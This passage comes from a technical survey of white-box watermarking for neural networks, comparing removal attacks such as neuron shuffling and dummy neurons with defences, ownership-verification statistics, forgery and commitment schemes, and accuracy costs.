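| A split into two | 2, 2, 1 | 5, 5, 4 | 2, −1.5, 3 | 14.5 | key doesn't fit | key doesn't fit |

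Swapping only changes the order of addition. Scaling works because ReLU only replaces negative numbers with zero. If the thief multiplies B's incoming weight and offset by 4, B's activation grows fourfold, and dividing the outgoing weight by 4 cancels the change. When he splits A, both copies have the same activation, so only the sum of their outgoing weights matters, and 2 − 1.5 is still 0.5.

Shuffling neurons harms accuracy only if the thief doesn't reorder the next layer to match. If he swaps A and B but not their outgoing weights, the output becomes 4 · 0.5 + 5 · 3 = 17, whereas if he swaps the outgoing weights too, it stays at 14.5. Bellafqira and Coatrieux state in their 2025 article on DICTION that shuffling harms accuracy, which is true only in the first case. In *Find the Lady*, De Sousa Trias, Mitrea and colleagues (2023) derive the same matching condition for layers of any size.

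### Why the message turns into noise

Shuffling the weights leaves every marked value in the file, but the verifier now multiplies those values by the wrong columns of the secret matrix. The projection is the same as if the matrix's columns had been shuffled instead, which amounts to using the wrong key, so about half the bits come out wrong.

Uchida and colleagues foresaw part of this in 2017. Their filter averages stay the same when a thief reorders the filters of the marked layer. But each average belongs to one of the layer's 64 input channels, which are the outputs of the previous layer's filters. If a thief reorders those earlier filters, the averages move in blocks of nine and no longer line up with the matrix used to read the watermark.

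De Sousa Trias, Mitrea and colleagues (2023), in *A hitchhiker's guide to white-box neural network watermarking robustness*, point out that DeepSigns has the opposite weakness. It reads the marked layer's outputs, so reordering that layer scrambles the message, but reordering the previous layer does not affect it. They then reordered every layer of networks for image classification, image segmentation and video compression, with no change in performance.

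| Scheme | Reordering the marked layer | Reordering the layer before | Measured after reordering every layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uchida and colleagues | Message survives | Message lost | 31% to 63% of bits wrong in four networks |
| DeepSigns | Message lost | Message survives | 31% and 38% of bits wrong in two networks |
| Tartaglione and colleagues | Message lost | Message lost | Correlation with the mark falls from 1.00 to between 0.11 and 0.50 in four networks |

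Both 31% error rates are exactly 31.25%, or five wrong bits in 16, so these messages may have been very short. If they were 16 bits long, a random message would match at least that well about one time in ten, so the error rates are weak evidence that part of the message survived.

Averaging doesn't protect against scaling either. If the thief multiplies one of the 64 filters by 1,000, the averages reflect little besides that filter.

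### Shuffling, scaling and flipping signs

*And Then There Were None* (Yan, Pan and colleagues, 2022) combines three such rewrites into one attack. The attack shuffles the neurons in each selected layer, scales randomly chosen neurons by positive factors and flips the signs of randomly chosen weights.

Flipping signs would normally change the result of a ReLU, but many networks normalise a neuron's weighted sum first:

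output = γ · (x − μ) / σ + β

Here x is the weighted sum, μ and σ are its stored mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are learned. If the thief flips the signs of the incoming weights, of μ and of γ, the output stays the same. With x = 3, μ = 1, σ = 1, γ = 2 and β = 0, the output is 2 · (3 − 1) = 4. After the flips it is −2 · (−3 + 1), which is also 4. These flips defeat schemes that store message bits in the signs of γ.

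*Cracking White-box DNN Watermarks via Invariant Neuron Transforms* (2023), published at a data-mining conference, describes an attack that reduced the messages of nine white-box schemes to almost random bits without changing what the models compute. The targets included Uchida's scheme, RIGA, DeepSigns and the greedy residuals of Liu and colleagues.

### Putting the neurons back in order

An owner who knows the neurons' original order can try to restore it before reading the message. Li, Wang and Zhu (2021), in *Fostering the Robustness of White-Box Deep Neural Network Watermarks by Neuron Alignment*, gave each neuron an identifying code. They generated 160 secret inputs that drive every neuron in the marked layer to an output near 0 or 2.5. Each neuron's 160 outputs form its code, a string of 160 bits. The codes differ enough that the owner can still identify a neuron when up to 40% of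 its bits have flipped.

In Li, Wang and Zhu's tests, shuffling alone reduced successful ownership checks to zero for all four schemes. In ResNet-18, realigning the neurons raised the success rate to between 95% and 99%. When the attacker also fine-tuned the network, the rate was 75% to 90% with inputs designed to withstand such changes. They acknowledge that rescaling could disrupt the codes, and suggest normalising the weights first.

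The secret inputs take up a lot of space. According to De Sousa Trias and colleagues, 160 inputs of 32 × 32 values contain 163,840 numbers, more than twice the 73,728 weights in the layer they help to realign. Their own counter-attack needs only the original network, which the owner presumably has anyway. For each original neuron, she looks for the neuron in the suspect layer whose incoming weights point in the most similar direction:

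match(i) = the j with the largest cos(wᵢ, w̃ⱼ)

For example, suppose an original neuron has the weights (3, 1) and the suspect layer contains (−1, 2.2) and (2.8, 1.2). Their cosine similarities to the original are −0.10 and 0.997, so the neuron is now in second place. The owner restores the order, rearranges the next layer's input channels to match, and continues with that layer.

The method relies on different neurons having clearly different weights. In *Find the Lady*, De Sousa Trias and colleagues examined two neurons in a VGG-16 image classifier that gave proportional outputs on the same inputs. But the cosine between their weights was only −0.02, so they were easy to tell apart. After the network was trained for another 2% of the original duration, matching returned every neuron in the layer to its original position. Ranking neurons by the size of their weights is much more fragile,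 because some sizes differed by only about 0.00001.

In the tests with Uchida's scheme, DeepSigns and Tartaglione's scheme, matching also restored the messages when the attacker had both shuffled the network and pruned, fine-tuned, quantised or added noise to it.

The cosine ignores a neuron's overall size, so the owner can find a scaled neuron without detecting the scaling. But scaling also changes the neuron's outgoing weights, which are incoming weights for the next layer. If a thief shrinks the second neuron to a tenth of its size and multiplies its outgoing weights by ten to compensate, a next-layer neuron with weights (3, 1) becomes (3, 10), and its cosine with the original drops from 1 to 0.58. The owner therefore has to restore each layer's scale before matching the next layer. She can find the scale by comparing the length of each neuron's incoming weight vector with the original,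 at least if the thief has not changed the weights much in other ways.

### Dummy neurons

Reordering and scaling leave the number of neurons unchanged. Yan, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation*, went further and added neurons that have no effect on the output. They created these dummy neurons in three ways:

- A zero neuron has incoming or outgoing weights that are all zero. It contributes nothing, but an inspector can spot it easily.
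- A clique is a group of neurons with identical incoming weights and outgoing weights that add up to zero. If their shared activation is 5 and the outgoing weights are 0.7, −1.1 and 0.4, the contributions are 3.5, −5.5 and 2, which cancel.
- A split replaces a real neuron with several copies whose outgoing weights add up to the original one.

The attacker then scales the new neurons to resemble the original ones and shuffles all the neurons in the layer. The attacker can also enlarge the filters of a convolutional network, for example from 3 × 3 to 5 × 5, by adding weights that cancel out.

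Most schemes' extraction programs can't run on the rewritten network. Uchida's matrix, for example, has one column for each average, and every additional input channel adds nine averages to a layer with 3 × 3 filters, so the matrix no longer fits. To measure the damage anyway, Yan and colleagues deleted the neurons with the smallest average weights until the layer had its expected size, then extracted the message.

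They attacked nine published schemes, each in networks trained according to that scheme's instructions. The attack did not change any network's performance.

| Scheme | Where it stores the message | Marked network and its performance | Reported error rate after an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uchida and colleagues | Weights | Wide residual network, 91.55% accuracy | Over 50% |
| RIGA | Weights | Inception-V3, 95.90% accuracy | 76.04% |
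| Greedy residuals | Weights | ResNet-18, 55.05% accuracy | 57.57% |
| IPR-GAN | Signs of γ | Image generator, quality score (FID) of 54.33 | At least 44.14% |
| Lottery | Pattern of pruned weights | ResNet, 66.40% accuracy | QR code unreadable |
| DeepSigns | Activations | Wide residual network, 89.94% accuracy | 47.59% |
| IPR-IC | Activations | Image captioning model, BLEU-1 score of 72.06 | 56.95% |
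| DeepIPR | γ computed from a secret "passport" | ResNet-18, 67.94% accuracy | 51.25% |
| Passport-aware normalisation | γ computed from a secret "passport" | ResNet-18, 74.78% accuracy | 56.17% |

Yan and colleagues rescale the error rates in their main results so that 50% is the point at which they count a message as removed. Before rescaling, that point lies between 34.50% and 46.26% of the bits being wrong. In most cases, the rescaled rate passed 50% when fewer than 5% of the neurons were dummies. Making 5% of the neurons dummies would add about 10% to the number of weights, since each layer gains both inputs and outputs.

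The rescaled DeepSigns figure of 47.59% converts back to exactly 65 wrong bits in a 160-bit message, or 40.6%. By the researchers' own rule, that message survived. It is too damaged to read, but random bits would match the original message at least this closely only about once in 90 tries, so the result is still weak evidence of a mark.

The lottery scheme is also a partial exception. It stores a QR code in the pattern of pruned weights, and adding a few dummy neurons changes the code's size enough to make it unreadable. But Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme stays robust if the verifier corrects for the size. So their conclusion that all nine schemes fail applies to the published extraction procedures, but not to every reasonable repair of them.

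They also considered a defender who knows how the attack works but doesn't have the original network. Starting at the first layer, she merges neurons whose incoming weights are proportional and adds up their outgoing weights. If the sum is zero, she deletes the merged neuron. This removed the dummy neurons, but the rescaled error rates stayed between 51.79% and 62.37% because the remaining neurons still had the wrong scale. They argue that a defender with the original network could restore the neurons' scale and order, but they don't test this.

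### CANON

In March 2026, Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!*, introduced CANON, a program that removes dummy neurons automatically. It treats each neuron or filter as a channel that carries a signal to later layers:

1. CANON runs a set of probe inputs through the suspect network and records how strongly each channel responds.
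2. It groups channels that are active for the same inputs and checks whether their responses are proportional.
3. It merges each group by adding up the outgoing weights, adjusted for scale. If the total is close to zero in every layer that receives the signal, it deletes the group. Otherwise it keeps one channel.
4. It rewrites all the later layers to match.

In the example with neuron A split into two, both copies have an activation of 5, and their outgoing weights of 2 and −1.5 merge into 0.5. If the thief had also doubled the second copy, its activation would be 10 and its outgoing weight −0.75. CANON would estimate a scale factor of 2 and get 2 + 2 · (−0.75) = 0.5 again.

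The last step matters because modern networks branch. ResNet adds the outputs of two paths, so both paths need the same channels in the same order. DenseNet concatenates outputs and passes them to many later layers. A repair that changes only one of these layers would break the network.

Jiang and colleagues tested CANON on the same nine schemes in four image classifiers: ResNet-18, EfficientNet, InceptionV3 and DenseNet. The attacker increased each layer's width by 20% or 50%, mixed different kinds of dummy neurons, and shuffled and rescaled channels. Most tests used MNIST, but they also tested ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with width increases of up to 100%. CANON left accuracy unchanged and made no structural changes to unattacked networks. It usually took around ten seconds.

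The reported 100% recovery means that every network's marked layers matched those of the clean original after reordering and, where necessary, rescaling. But running the extraction program directly on CANON's output, without using the original to restore the order, gave very different results. The table shows the share of wrong bits in ResNet-18 after an attack that used zero neurons to make each layer 20% wider.

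| Scheme | After the attack | After CANON, read directly | After CANON, matched to the original | Read directly, if the attacker had not shuffled or rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uchida and colleagues | 43.0% | 42.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Greedy residuals | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0% | 49.2% |
| DeepSigns | 44.5% | 51.6% | 0% | 0% |
| RIGA | 54.7% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 3.1% |

Except for RIGA's, the messages were still close to random until the owner compared the network with the original. CANON removes the redundant channels without the original, but it cannot determine the order in which the owner's program requires the remaining ones. Its results therefore support Yan and colleagues' view that recovery depends on having the original. Jiang and colleagues' advance is to demonstrate this recovery in branching networks and against mixed attacks.

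RIGA's result is surprisingly good given that the channels are in the wrong order. As with heavy pruning, its learned extractor may be outputting the owner's message even for weights unlike those it was trained on, and Jiang and colleagues don't report testing it on an unmarked network.

The experiments also don't test fine-tuning after the attack. The copies of a split neuron have different outgoing weights, so further training would change them differently, and their responses would gradually stop being proportional. CANON allows some deviation, but the experiments don't show how much fine-tuning it can handle.

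CANON's most important limit is that it doesn't carry channel changes through attention layers or LayerNorm, which appear throughout transformers. LayerNorm subtracts the average of all the channels and divides by their standard deviation, so adding or removing one channel affects all the others. For example, it turns the values 1 and 3 into −1 and 1, but if someone duplicates the second channel, 1, 3 and 3 become −1.41, 0.71 and 0.71.

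This also makes it harder for a thief to add channels there, but he can still reorder them, because LayerNorm then gives the same values in a different order. He can also split neurons inside a feed-forward layer, where no normalisation comes between the incoming and outgoing weights. CANON could perhaps clean up such a layer on its own, but Jiang and colleagues tested only convolutional networks, so their results provide little evidence about language models.

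### How the classes compare

Training a message into a network protects it no better against this kind of rewriting than editing it in afterward, because the thief rewrites the finished file. Uchida's scheme and DeepSigns both train the message in, and both fail when the thief rewrites the layers they depend on. Edits at secret positions, such as EmMark or the timestamp of Brown and colleagues, should also fail if the verifier looks up those positions in a reordered file.

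Whether the owner has stored the original weights matters more. EmMark's owner already keeps them and could use them to put the neurons back in order before checking for the watermark. The timestamp's verifier normally doesn't need the original weights, but would need them after a shuffle.

Matching neurons to those of the original network doesn't help if their order is the message, as in the scheme of Fernandez and colleagues. Putting the neurons back in their original order gives the unmarked network, with no trace of the order that identified the customer. Fernandez and colleagues note that attackers already use similar operations to evade detection.

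A watermark can survive a rewrite if it is read from features designed to stay the same, but this works only for the rewrites its designers considered. Uchida's filter averages withstand one kind of reordering. The Lenovo researchers' scheme for language models withstands reordering and uniform scaling of the embedding columns, as well as changes inside the attention layer that cancel out.

The published procedure does not cover rotation, at least as described. Llama models use a simpler normalisation that divides by the root mean square of the channels without subtracting their average. A thief can move the learned gains into the next weights, rotate all the channels together and reverse the rotation wherever the channels enter a layer. The outputs stay the same because a rotation doesn't change the root mean square. But each new embedding column is a mixture of the old ones, so matching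 columns one by one can't restore the marked rows. The owner could probably work out the rotation from the original embedding table, which she has to store anyway, but she would have to add that step to the procedure.

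## From extracted bits to proof of ownership

An owner who recovers her message from a suspect model still has to convince a judge that the match isn't an accident and that she didn't choose her key to fit the model. She can rule out an accident with arithmetic alone, but it is harder to show that she didn't fit the key, because a key that matches a given model is easy to construct.

### How often chance would match a message

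Suppose the owner fixed her message and key in advance, and each bit read from an unrelated model matches hers with probability one half. The probability of at least m matches in n bits is

P = (1/2ⁿ) · Σ_{k=m}^{n} C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k bits out of n. With four bits, for instance, at least three match in 5 of the 16 possible cases, or 31%. For long messages, Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple upper limit:

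P ≤ exp(−2(m − n/2)² / n)

Take 192 matches out of 256, a BER of 0.25. That is 64 more than the 128 expected by chance, so the exponent is −2 · 64² / 256 = −32. The probability is therefore below e^(−32), or about 1.3 × 10^(−14). The exact sum is smaller still:

| Matches out of 256 | BER | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 160 or more | 0.375 | 3.8 × 10^(−5) |
| 192 or more | 0.25 | 2.4 × 10^(−16) |
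| 227 or more | 0.11 | 1.5 × 10^(−39) |

Yao and colleagues want the probability of a false alarm to stay below 2^(−128) per model, which takes 227 matches. Even with a threshold of 192 matches, an owner who checks a million unrelated models has about a 2.4 × 10^(−10) chance of a false alarm.

The calculation assumes that the bits match independently. In Uchida's scheme they do if the owner draws her key matrix at random without having seen the suspect's weights, because each row is then equally likely to give a positive or a negative sum, whatever those weights are. Schemes with a learned projection do not guarantee this, because one network produces all the bits and many of them could be right or wrong together.

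The coin-flip model doesn't fit EmMark either, although Zhang and Koushanfar use it to calculate that a 40-bit message would match by chance with a probability of 9.09 × 10^(−13). They tried to extract the message from four unmarked models and matched 0% of the bits, where coin flips would have matched about half. EmMark subtracts the original weights from the suspect model's. One of the four was the original model, so every difference for that model was zero, which matches neither +1 nor −1. All four appear to be versions of OPT-2.7B, so the test provides little evidence about unrelated models.

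### Fitting the key to the weights

The calculation also assumes that nobody fitted the key to the suspect model. In *Rethinking Deep Neural Network Ownership Verification* (2019), Fan, Ng and Chan took a network marked with Uchida's scheme, froze its weights and trained a new key matrix to extract a different message. After about 50 seconds, or 2.5% of the time needed to train the network, the forged matrix extracted all 256 bits correctly. The forgery needed no training data, and the forged message survived fine-tuning on two other tasks without an error.

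This is an ambiguity attack, and it requires no training. With the weights (0.2, −0.1, 0.3), the matrix row (1, −1, 0.5) gives 0.45, which reads as 1. A forger who wants a 0 uses (−1, 1, −0.5) instead. He can draw a random matrix, flip the sign of every row that gives the wrong bit, and read any message he likes from any network. This works even on a network that its developer never marked, so a perfect extraction does not by itself prove ownership.

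Demanding projections far from zero wouldn't help much. In Uchida's layer with 576 averages, a 256-bit mark gives the averages a typical size of about 0.28. Changing each entry of a row by about 0.03 in the right direction would move that row's projection by 5. The entries normally vary by about 1, so nobody would notice the change.

Fan and colleagues state that forgery is always possible when a network's performance doesn't depend on the mark. Their proof assumes the forger can freely adjust the key and message until they fit, but a judge can impose rules that prevent this.

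### Registering the key in advance

The owner can show that she didn't fit her key to a released model by fixing the key before release. She computes a hash of her message, her key and a random number, and publishes it with a trusted timestamp. Cryptographers call this a commitment. Bellafqira and Coatrieux suggest an authorised time server or a decentralised protocol for the timestamp. The hash doesn't reveal the key, and she can't later find a different key with the same hash. In a dispute, she reveals the key, and the judge recomputes the hash and checks the date.

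*From Bits to Beliefs* (2026), which describes a black-box scheme for language models, points out that stronger error correction can't prevent forgery, because a forged key produces no errors. A commitment does prevent it, and also stops the owner from searching afterwards for a seed that happens to decode from someone else's model. She could still register many keys and reveal only the one that matches. With a million registered keys, the chance of a false 192-bit match rises to about 2.4 × 10^(−10), so a judge should ask how many keys she registered.

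*False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) sets out the judge's procedure for trigger-based schemes. The judge accepts a claim if the mark appears in both the claimant's model and the suspect's, and the claimant's commitment is valid and predates any the suspect made. If the owner registers before releasing the model, a thief who forges a key from the released model can't obtain an earlier date, though an insider who takes the model before release and registers first presumably could.

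Timestamps also don't stop a dishonest claimant from preparing a key that will match models nobody has trained yet. Liu, Zhang and colleagues built trigger images that mislead independently trained classifiers in the same way. They used these images to make successful false claims against every scheme they tested and against the model behind Amazon's Rekognition service. *FIT-Print* (2025) reports similar attacks on three fingerprinting methods.

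A random matrix should resist this, because independently trained networks have unrelated weights. A learned projection is much more exposed. The last step of DICTION's projection network is

σ(W₂h + c)

where h holds the values of its hidden layer and c is a list of offsets. If a claimant sets W₂ to zero and makes each offset strongly positive for a 1 and strongly negative for a 0, the network outputs her message whatever model she tests. She could register it today and claim every model released tomorrow.

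An honest owner's projection also needs checking, because DICTION trains it to distinguish the marked network only from the original. Bellafqira and Coatrieux argue that this training keeps false alarms rare, but they report no measurements on independently trained networks.

A judge could measure the risk by running the registered projection on unrelated networks trained for the same task. Liu, Zhang and colleagues discuss where to set the limit for a match. Using the highest match among unrelated models catches most thieves but makes false claims easier, while using the lowest match among known copies has the opposite effect. They consider an average of the two groups the most sensible choice in practice. If a projection outputs the owner's message for every network, all of these limits would be close to 100%, which should be enough to expose it.

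### Deriving the message from the key

NeuralMark makes forgery harder without a registry, because its message has to be the hash of the secret matrix.

Yao and colleagues tried to forge watermarks in ResNet-18. They matched every bit in Uchida's scheme and in a later scheme that takes a majority vote over noisy readings, but about 49% of bits in NeuralMark. The NeuralMark test used only ten random messages, so it shows the match rate expected by chance and doesn't measure resistance to a determined attack. NeuralMark's protection comes from its hash, which nobody knows how to reverse.

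A forger can still try one matrix after another. If the limit is 192 matches, this would take about 4 × 10^15 attempts, or 47 days at a billion attempts per second. At 227 matches, it would take about 2 × 10^22 years at the same rate. A limit that is strict enough for a registered key can therefore be too lenient for an unregistered hashed key.

ChainMarks, a 2025 black-box scheme by Choi and colleagues, creates trigger images by repeatedly hashing the owner's secret seed, with each result becoming one image. The owner converts her digital signature into a list of class labels and trains the network to assign those labels to the images in order.

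A forger can easily adjust two images until the network gives them the labels he wants, but then one image will no longer be the hash of the other, as the hash chain requires. The chain also lets the owner reveal her triggers in stages, starting with the last ones she generated, because nobody can work out the earlier triggers from the later ones. White-box schemes that use secret inputs could presumably generate those inputs in the same way.

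Choi and colleagues' method for setting the threshold is less convincing. They fed ten million random images to a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The network put more than 99% of them in one class and never used five of the ten classes. From this they calculate that 14 correct labels out of 100 would be enough for a claim, with a chance of error below 10^(−7). But the calculation assumes that the owner's 100 labels include ten from each class. If the labels are chosen at random, about one signature in eight contains the favoured class at least 14 times, and nearly all of those would pass by accident. They also describe a 90% match as beyond doubt, and that is a much safer threshold.

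### Who held the original first

A hash doesn't show who marked a model first. A thief can embed his own properly hashed message in a stolen copy, which then contains both marks. Yao and colleagues argue that only the owner can produce a version without the other party's mark. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* settles rival claims similarly, based on which party can supply the unmarked original.

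This test can fail when the verifier reads the mark by subtracting the original weights, as in EmMark. The forger doesn't have to change the stolen model at all. He can invent an original to go with it:

| | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's original | 4 | 5 |
| Released model, after the owner adds 1 to the first weight | 5 | 5 |
| Forger's invented original, made by subtracting 1 from the second weight | 5 | 4 |

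Each party finds its own mark in the other's original. The first weight is 5 in the forger's "original" and 4 in the owner's, and this difference of +1 is the owner's mark. The second weight is 5 in the owner's original and 4 in the forger's, and this difference of +1 is the forger's mark.

Zhang and Koushanfar answer that a forger can't reproduce the marked positions, because they depend on the activations of the private full-precision model. But the judge sees only what each side submits. The forger could convert the stolen weights to full precision, compute activations from those, and try different seeds until the positions support his claim. The judge then has to decide who held the original first, which the owner can prove most simply with a dated commitment to the original weights and activations.

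### Passports

Fan and colleagues' own remedy is to make the network's accuracy depend on the key. A passport layer computes the scale γ and shift β of a normalisation layer from secret inputs called passports, instead of learning them directly:

γ = Avg(W ∗ P_γ) and β = Avg(W ∗ P_β)

W holds the weights of the preceding convolutional layer, P_γ and P_β are the passports, ∗ is convolution and Avg is the average. In a simplified example with a plain weighted sum, the weights (0.6, −0.2) and the passport (2, 1) give a scale of 1.2 − 0.2 = 1. With the wrong passport (−1, 2), the scale is −1, and the next layer receives values with the wrong sign.

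The owner can also store a message in the signs of the scales. She codes each bit bᵢ as +1 or −1 and adds a penalty to the training loss:

R = Σᵢ max(0, 0.1 − γᵢbᵢ)

On CIFAR-10, accuracy with the genuine passports was almost the same as an ordinary network's, but with forged ones it fell to about 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes. A claimant therefore has to present passports that both give the right message and keep the network working.

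If the owner ships the passports with the model, predictions take about 10% more computation and every customer holds the secret. She can instead train the network to work with either ordinary scales or passports, give customers the ordinary version, and add the passport layers only for verification.

Chen, Tian and colleagues (2023) showed in *Effective Ambiguity Attack Against Passport-based DNN Intellectual Property Protection Schemes* that passports other than the genuine ones also work. They retrained a passport-protected ResNet-18 on all the training data, starting from different combinations of signs. Accuracy stayed close to the original 94.70%, although only about 60% of the 64 signs matched the owner's.

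Their attack needs much less data. Ordinary fine-tuning rarely changes the sign of a scale, so they insert a small two-layer network after the scales to make sign changes easier. They then train the scales, the shifts and the inserted network on the ordinary task, leaving the other weights unchanged. With less than 10% of the training data, they came within two percentage points of the original accuracy.

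The algorithm produces substitute scales and shifts, but the forger would still have to solve a set of linear equations to present a passport that generates them. Even so, the attack undermines the assumption that only the owner can make the network perform well. A registered passport would still help the owner, because the forger can create his only after he has the model.

### A passport inside a low-rank adapter

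Oh, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL: Entangled White-box Watermarks on Low-Rank Adaptation*, use passports to protect LoRA adapters, which people often share publicly. (Dai and colleagues' SEAL is a different scheme.) An ordinary adapter changes a weight matrix W to W + BA, where B and A are two small trained matrices. SEAL places a fixed secret matrix C between them:

W′ = W + BCA

Training adjusts B and A to work with C, without an extra loss term. The owner also keeps a second secret matrix, C_p, and alternates between C and C_p during training, so the adapter learns to work with either. Before release, she factors C into C₁C₂ and publishes BC₁ and C₂A, which together look like an ordinary adapter.

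Someone who has the original B and A can recover C from the published product. This is useful for checking a suspect model privately, but Oh and colleagues acknowledge that it proves nothing to a third party. For example, with single numbers in place of matrices, B = 2, C = 3 and A = 4 give a published product of 24. A forger can claim that his B and A are both 1 and that his secret C is 24, which gives the same product.

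The judge therefore asks for both passports. The claimed B, C and A must reproduce the published adapter, and replacing C with C_p must barely change the adapter's performance. For the genuine owner, average accuracy on a set of common-sense tests changed by 0.5 percentage points on Llama 2 7B, 0.3 on Gemma-2B and 3.7 on Mistral-7B. Oh and colleagues assume that a forger doesn't have the fine-tuning data and so can't train a second passport.

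But a forger may not need to train one. The rule as stated requires only that the two passports give different adapters. He could invent a factorisation, then submit the first matrix scaled up by 1% as the second. Performance would barely change, and he would pass. The judge would at least have to require that the two matrices differ substantially, or that the claimant registered both before release.

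SEAL works better as a mark that the owner checks privately. Oh and colleagues could still detect C until they set 99.9% of the adapter's weights to zero, which ruined its performance. C also survived further fine-tuning and, on Gemma-2B, compression of the adapter from rank 32 to rank 1. The table gives average scores on the common-sense tests, in percent.

| Model | Ordinary LoRA | SEAL | SEAL with C drawn from a normal distribution |
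|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 81.67 | 82.73 | 83.78 |
| Llama 2 13B | 84.98 | 85.60 | 86.56 |
| Llama 3 8B | 85.10 | 85.94 | 88.02 |
| Gemma-2B | 78.43 | 77.55 | 78.68 |
| Mistral-7B | 87.07 | 84.84 | 87.85 |

The normally distributed version beat ordinary LoRA on all five models. The other version lowered Mistral's score by 2.2 points, which makes it harder to accept Oh and colleagues' claim of no loss for that version. On a set of image-and-text tasks, SEAL lowered average accuracy from 66.9% to 63.1%, and they describe the two results as comparable.

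### Real disputes

*Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) describes two real cases from 2024. In January, an anonymous user uploaded a large language model called Miqu to the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, confirmed that it was an internal Mistral model, leaked by an employee of a customer with early access. He said publicly that the leaked copy was watermarked, but he didn't say what kind of mark it carried or whether the mark had helped to identify the customer.

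Later that year, a team released Llama3-V, a model derived from MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, without crediting the original. MiniCPM's developers pointed out that Llama3-V could read characters on ancient bamboo slips, a skill they had taught their own model with unpublished images. This skill is a fingerprint, since they had not added it to prove ownership. After public criticism, the Llama3-V team admitted the violation and withdrew the model.

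No embedded watermark is known to have decided either case. Nobody disputed Mistral's ownership, and the Llama3-V team conceded. Neither case tested whether a judge would accept an extracted message if a rival with their own key objected.

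## Accuracy, capacity and computing cost compared

### Editing and training the same network

In 2017, Uchida and colleagues embedded a 256-bit message in the same network architecture in two ways, by editing the weights after training and by adding a loss term during training. Editing the weights reduced accuracy far more than adding the loss term did.

For the edit, they took a wide residual network trained on CIFAR-10, with a test error of 8.04%, and changed the filter averages w of one layer without any further training. The new averages minimise

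E(w) = ½‖w − w₀‖² + λE_R(w)

where w₀ holds the original averages and E_R is the watermark loss from their training-time scheme. The first term keeps the averages close to their old values. It takes the place of the task loss, so nothing in the formula depends on how well the network classifies images.

| λ | Typical change in an average | Wrong bits out of 256 | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 136 | 8.04% |
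| 1 | 0.025 | 83 | 8.52% |
| 10 | 0.076 | 0 | 10.57% |
| 100 | 0.167 | 0 | 13.00% |

The typical changes are calculated from the reported distances, assuming the edit was made in the layer with 576 averages. At λ = 1 the bit error rate (BER) was 0.324, too high to read the message. At λ = 10 every bit was correct, but the network misclassified 253 more of the 10,000 test images, an increase of 2.53 percentage points. By contrast, the test error was 7.97% when the message was embedded by training from scratch, and 7.70% when a finished network was retrained with the loss term (7.66% without a message).

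The size of the change can't explain this gap, because the trained-in message is much stronger. By the estimate used earlier for detecting marks, it needs averages of about 0.28, nearly four times the typical change at λ = 10. Training could accommodate this because all the other weights adapted, but they didn't adapt after the edit.

The edit also treats every average as equally important to the task. Suppose the sum of two weights has to rise by 0.1 to encode a bit, and changes of d₁ and d₂ raise the task loss by 100d₁² + d₂². Raising both weights by 0.05 adds about 0.25 to the loss, while putting almost the whole change on the second weight adds about 0.01. Minimising ‖w − w₀‖² gives the equal split, whereas training with the task loss would favour the split that raises the loss less.

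Uchida and colleagues' experiment is good evidence against one kind of edit, which is made without regard to the task and has no repair step. It is weaker evidence against editing in general, because they tried no value of λ between 1 and 10 and because 256 bits is a lot to embed in 576 averages. By the same estimate, a message of equal strength in their largest layer, which has 2,304 averages, would need changes only a fifth as large.

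### Edits that avoid the damage

Li and colleagues objected in their 2021 survey that the effect of direct edits on performance is hard to estimate. That was fair after Uchida's result, but some later schemes avoid the problem. Reordering a transformer's neurons does not change its output in exact arithmetic, and EmMark edits weights that should tolerate a small change. The objection still applies when weights are chosen without considering how well they tolerate change.

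The survey also says that the distinction between blind and non-blind watermarks makes no sense for neural networks. A blind watermark is one that the verifier can read without the unmarked original. Li and colleagues reasoned that there is no original, because training produces the weights and embeds the message at the same time. Editing a finished network does leave an original, and several of the language-model schemes require storing it, which accuracy figures don't reflect.

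Neither class has a clear lead in capacity:

| Scheme | How the owner writes the message | Network | Message | Effect on the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest-bit replacement | Weight editing | Image classifier, 460,000 weights | 8.3 million bits | Accuracy 0.14 points lower |
| Fernandez and colleagues, all changes combined | Weight editing | Llama, 7 billion weights | 1,280 bits | 1.77% of predicted tokens differ |
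| EmMark | Weight editing | OPT-2.7B, four-bit | 7,680 bits | Perplexity unchanged |
| SEAL, by Dai and colleagues | Weight editing | Language models, 7 to 8 billion weights | 64 bits | Task scores change by 2.2 points on average |
| Uchida and colleagues | Training-time | Wide residual network | 256 bits | Test error 0.07 points lower |
| Repeating threshold | Training-time | Wide residual network | 7,168 bits | Test error 0.42 points lower |
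| Ding and colleagues | Training-time | Llama 2 7B | 8 bits | Perplexity up from 5.30 to 5.91 |

The largest message by far is also the most fragile. Capacity means little unless the message also has to survive something.

Among the language models, the edits carry more bits than the trained-in message and mostly reduce quality less, the reverse of what Uchida's test would suggest. But the verifier reads the message from weights in the two schemes with almost no effect on quality, and from activations in SEAL and the scheme of Ding and colleagues. Both activation schemes reduce quality more, although one is an edit and the other is trained in. With so few schemes this is only a hint, but the choice between weights and activations may matter as much here as the choice between editing and training.

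### Seconds, epochs and hundreds of networks

The fastest edits to language models take a few seconds or less. An edit with a repair step is slower because the repair is a training run.

Uchida and colleagues trained with their loss term for 200 epochs, but embedding a mark can take much less training. MPAI's 2026 specification of watermarking technologies reports that the same kind of mark became readable after an average of 500 batches of training data, which is about two thirds of one pass through CIFAR-10 with Uchida's batches of 64 images. The loss term made training about 17% slower. These figures are for networks still in training, and small later changes to the weights could erase a mark that has only just become readable.

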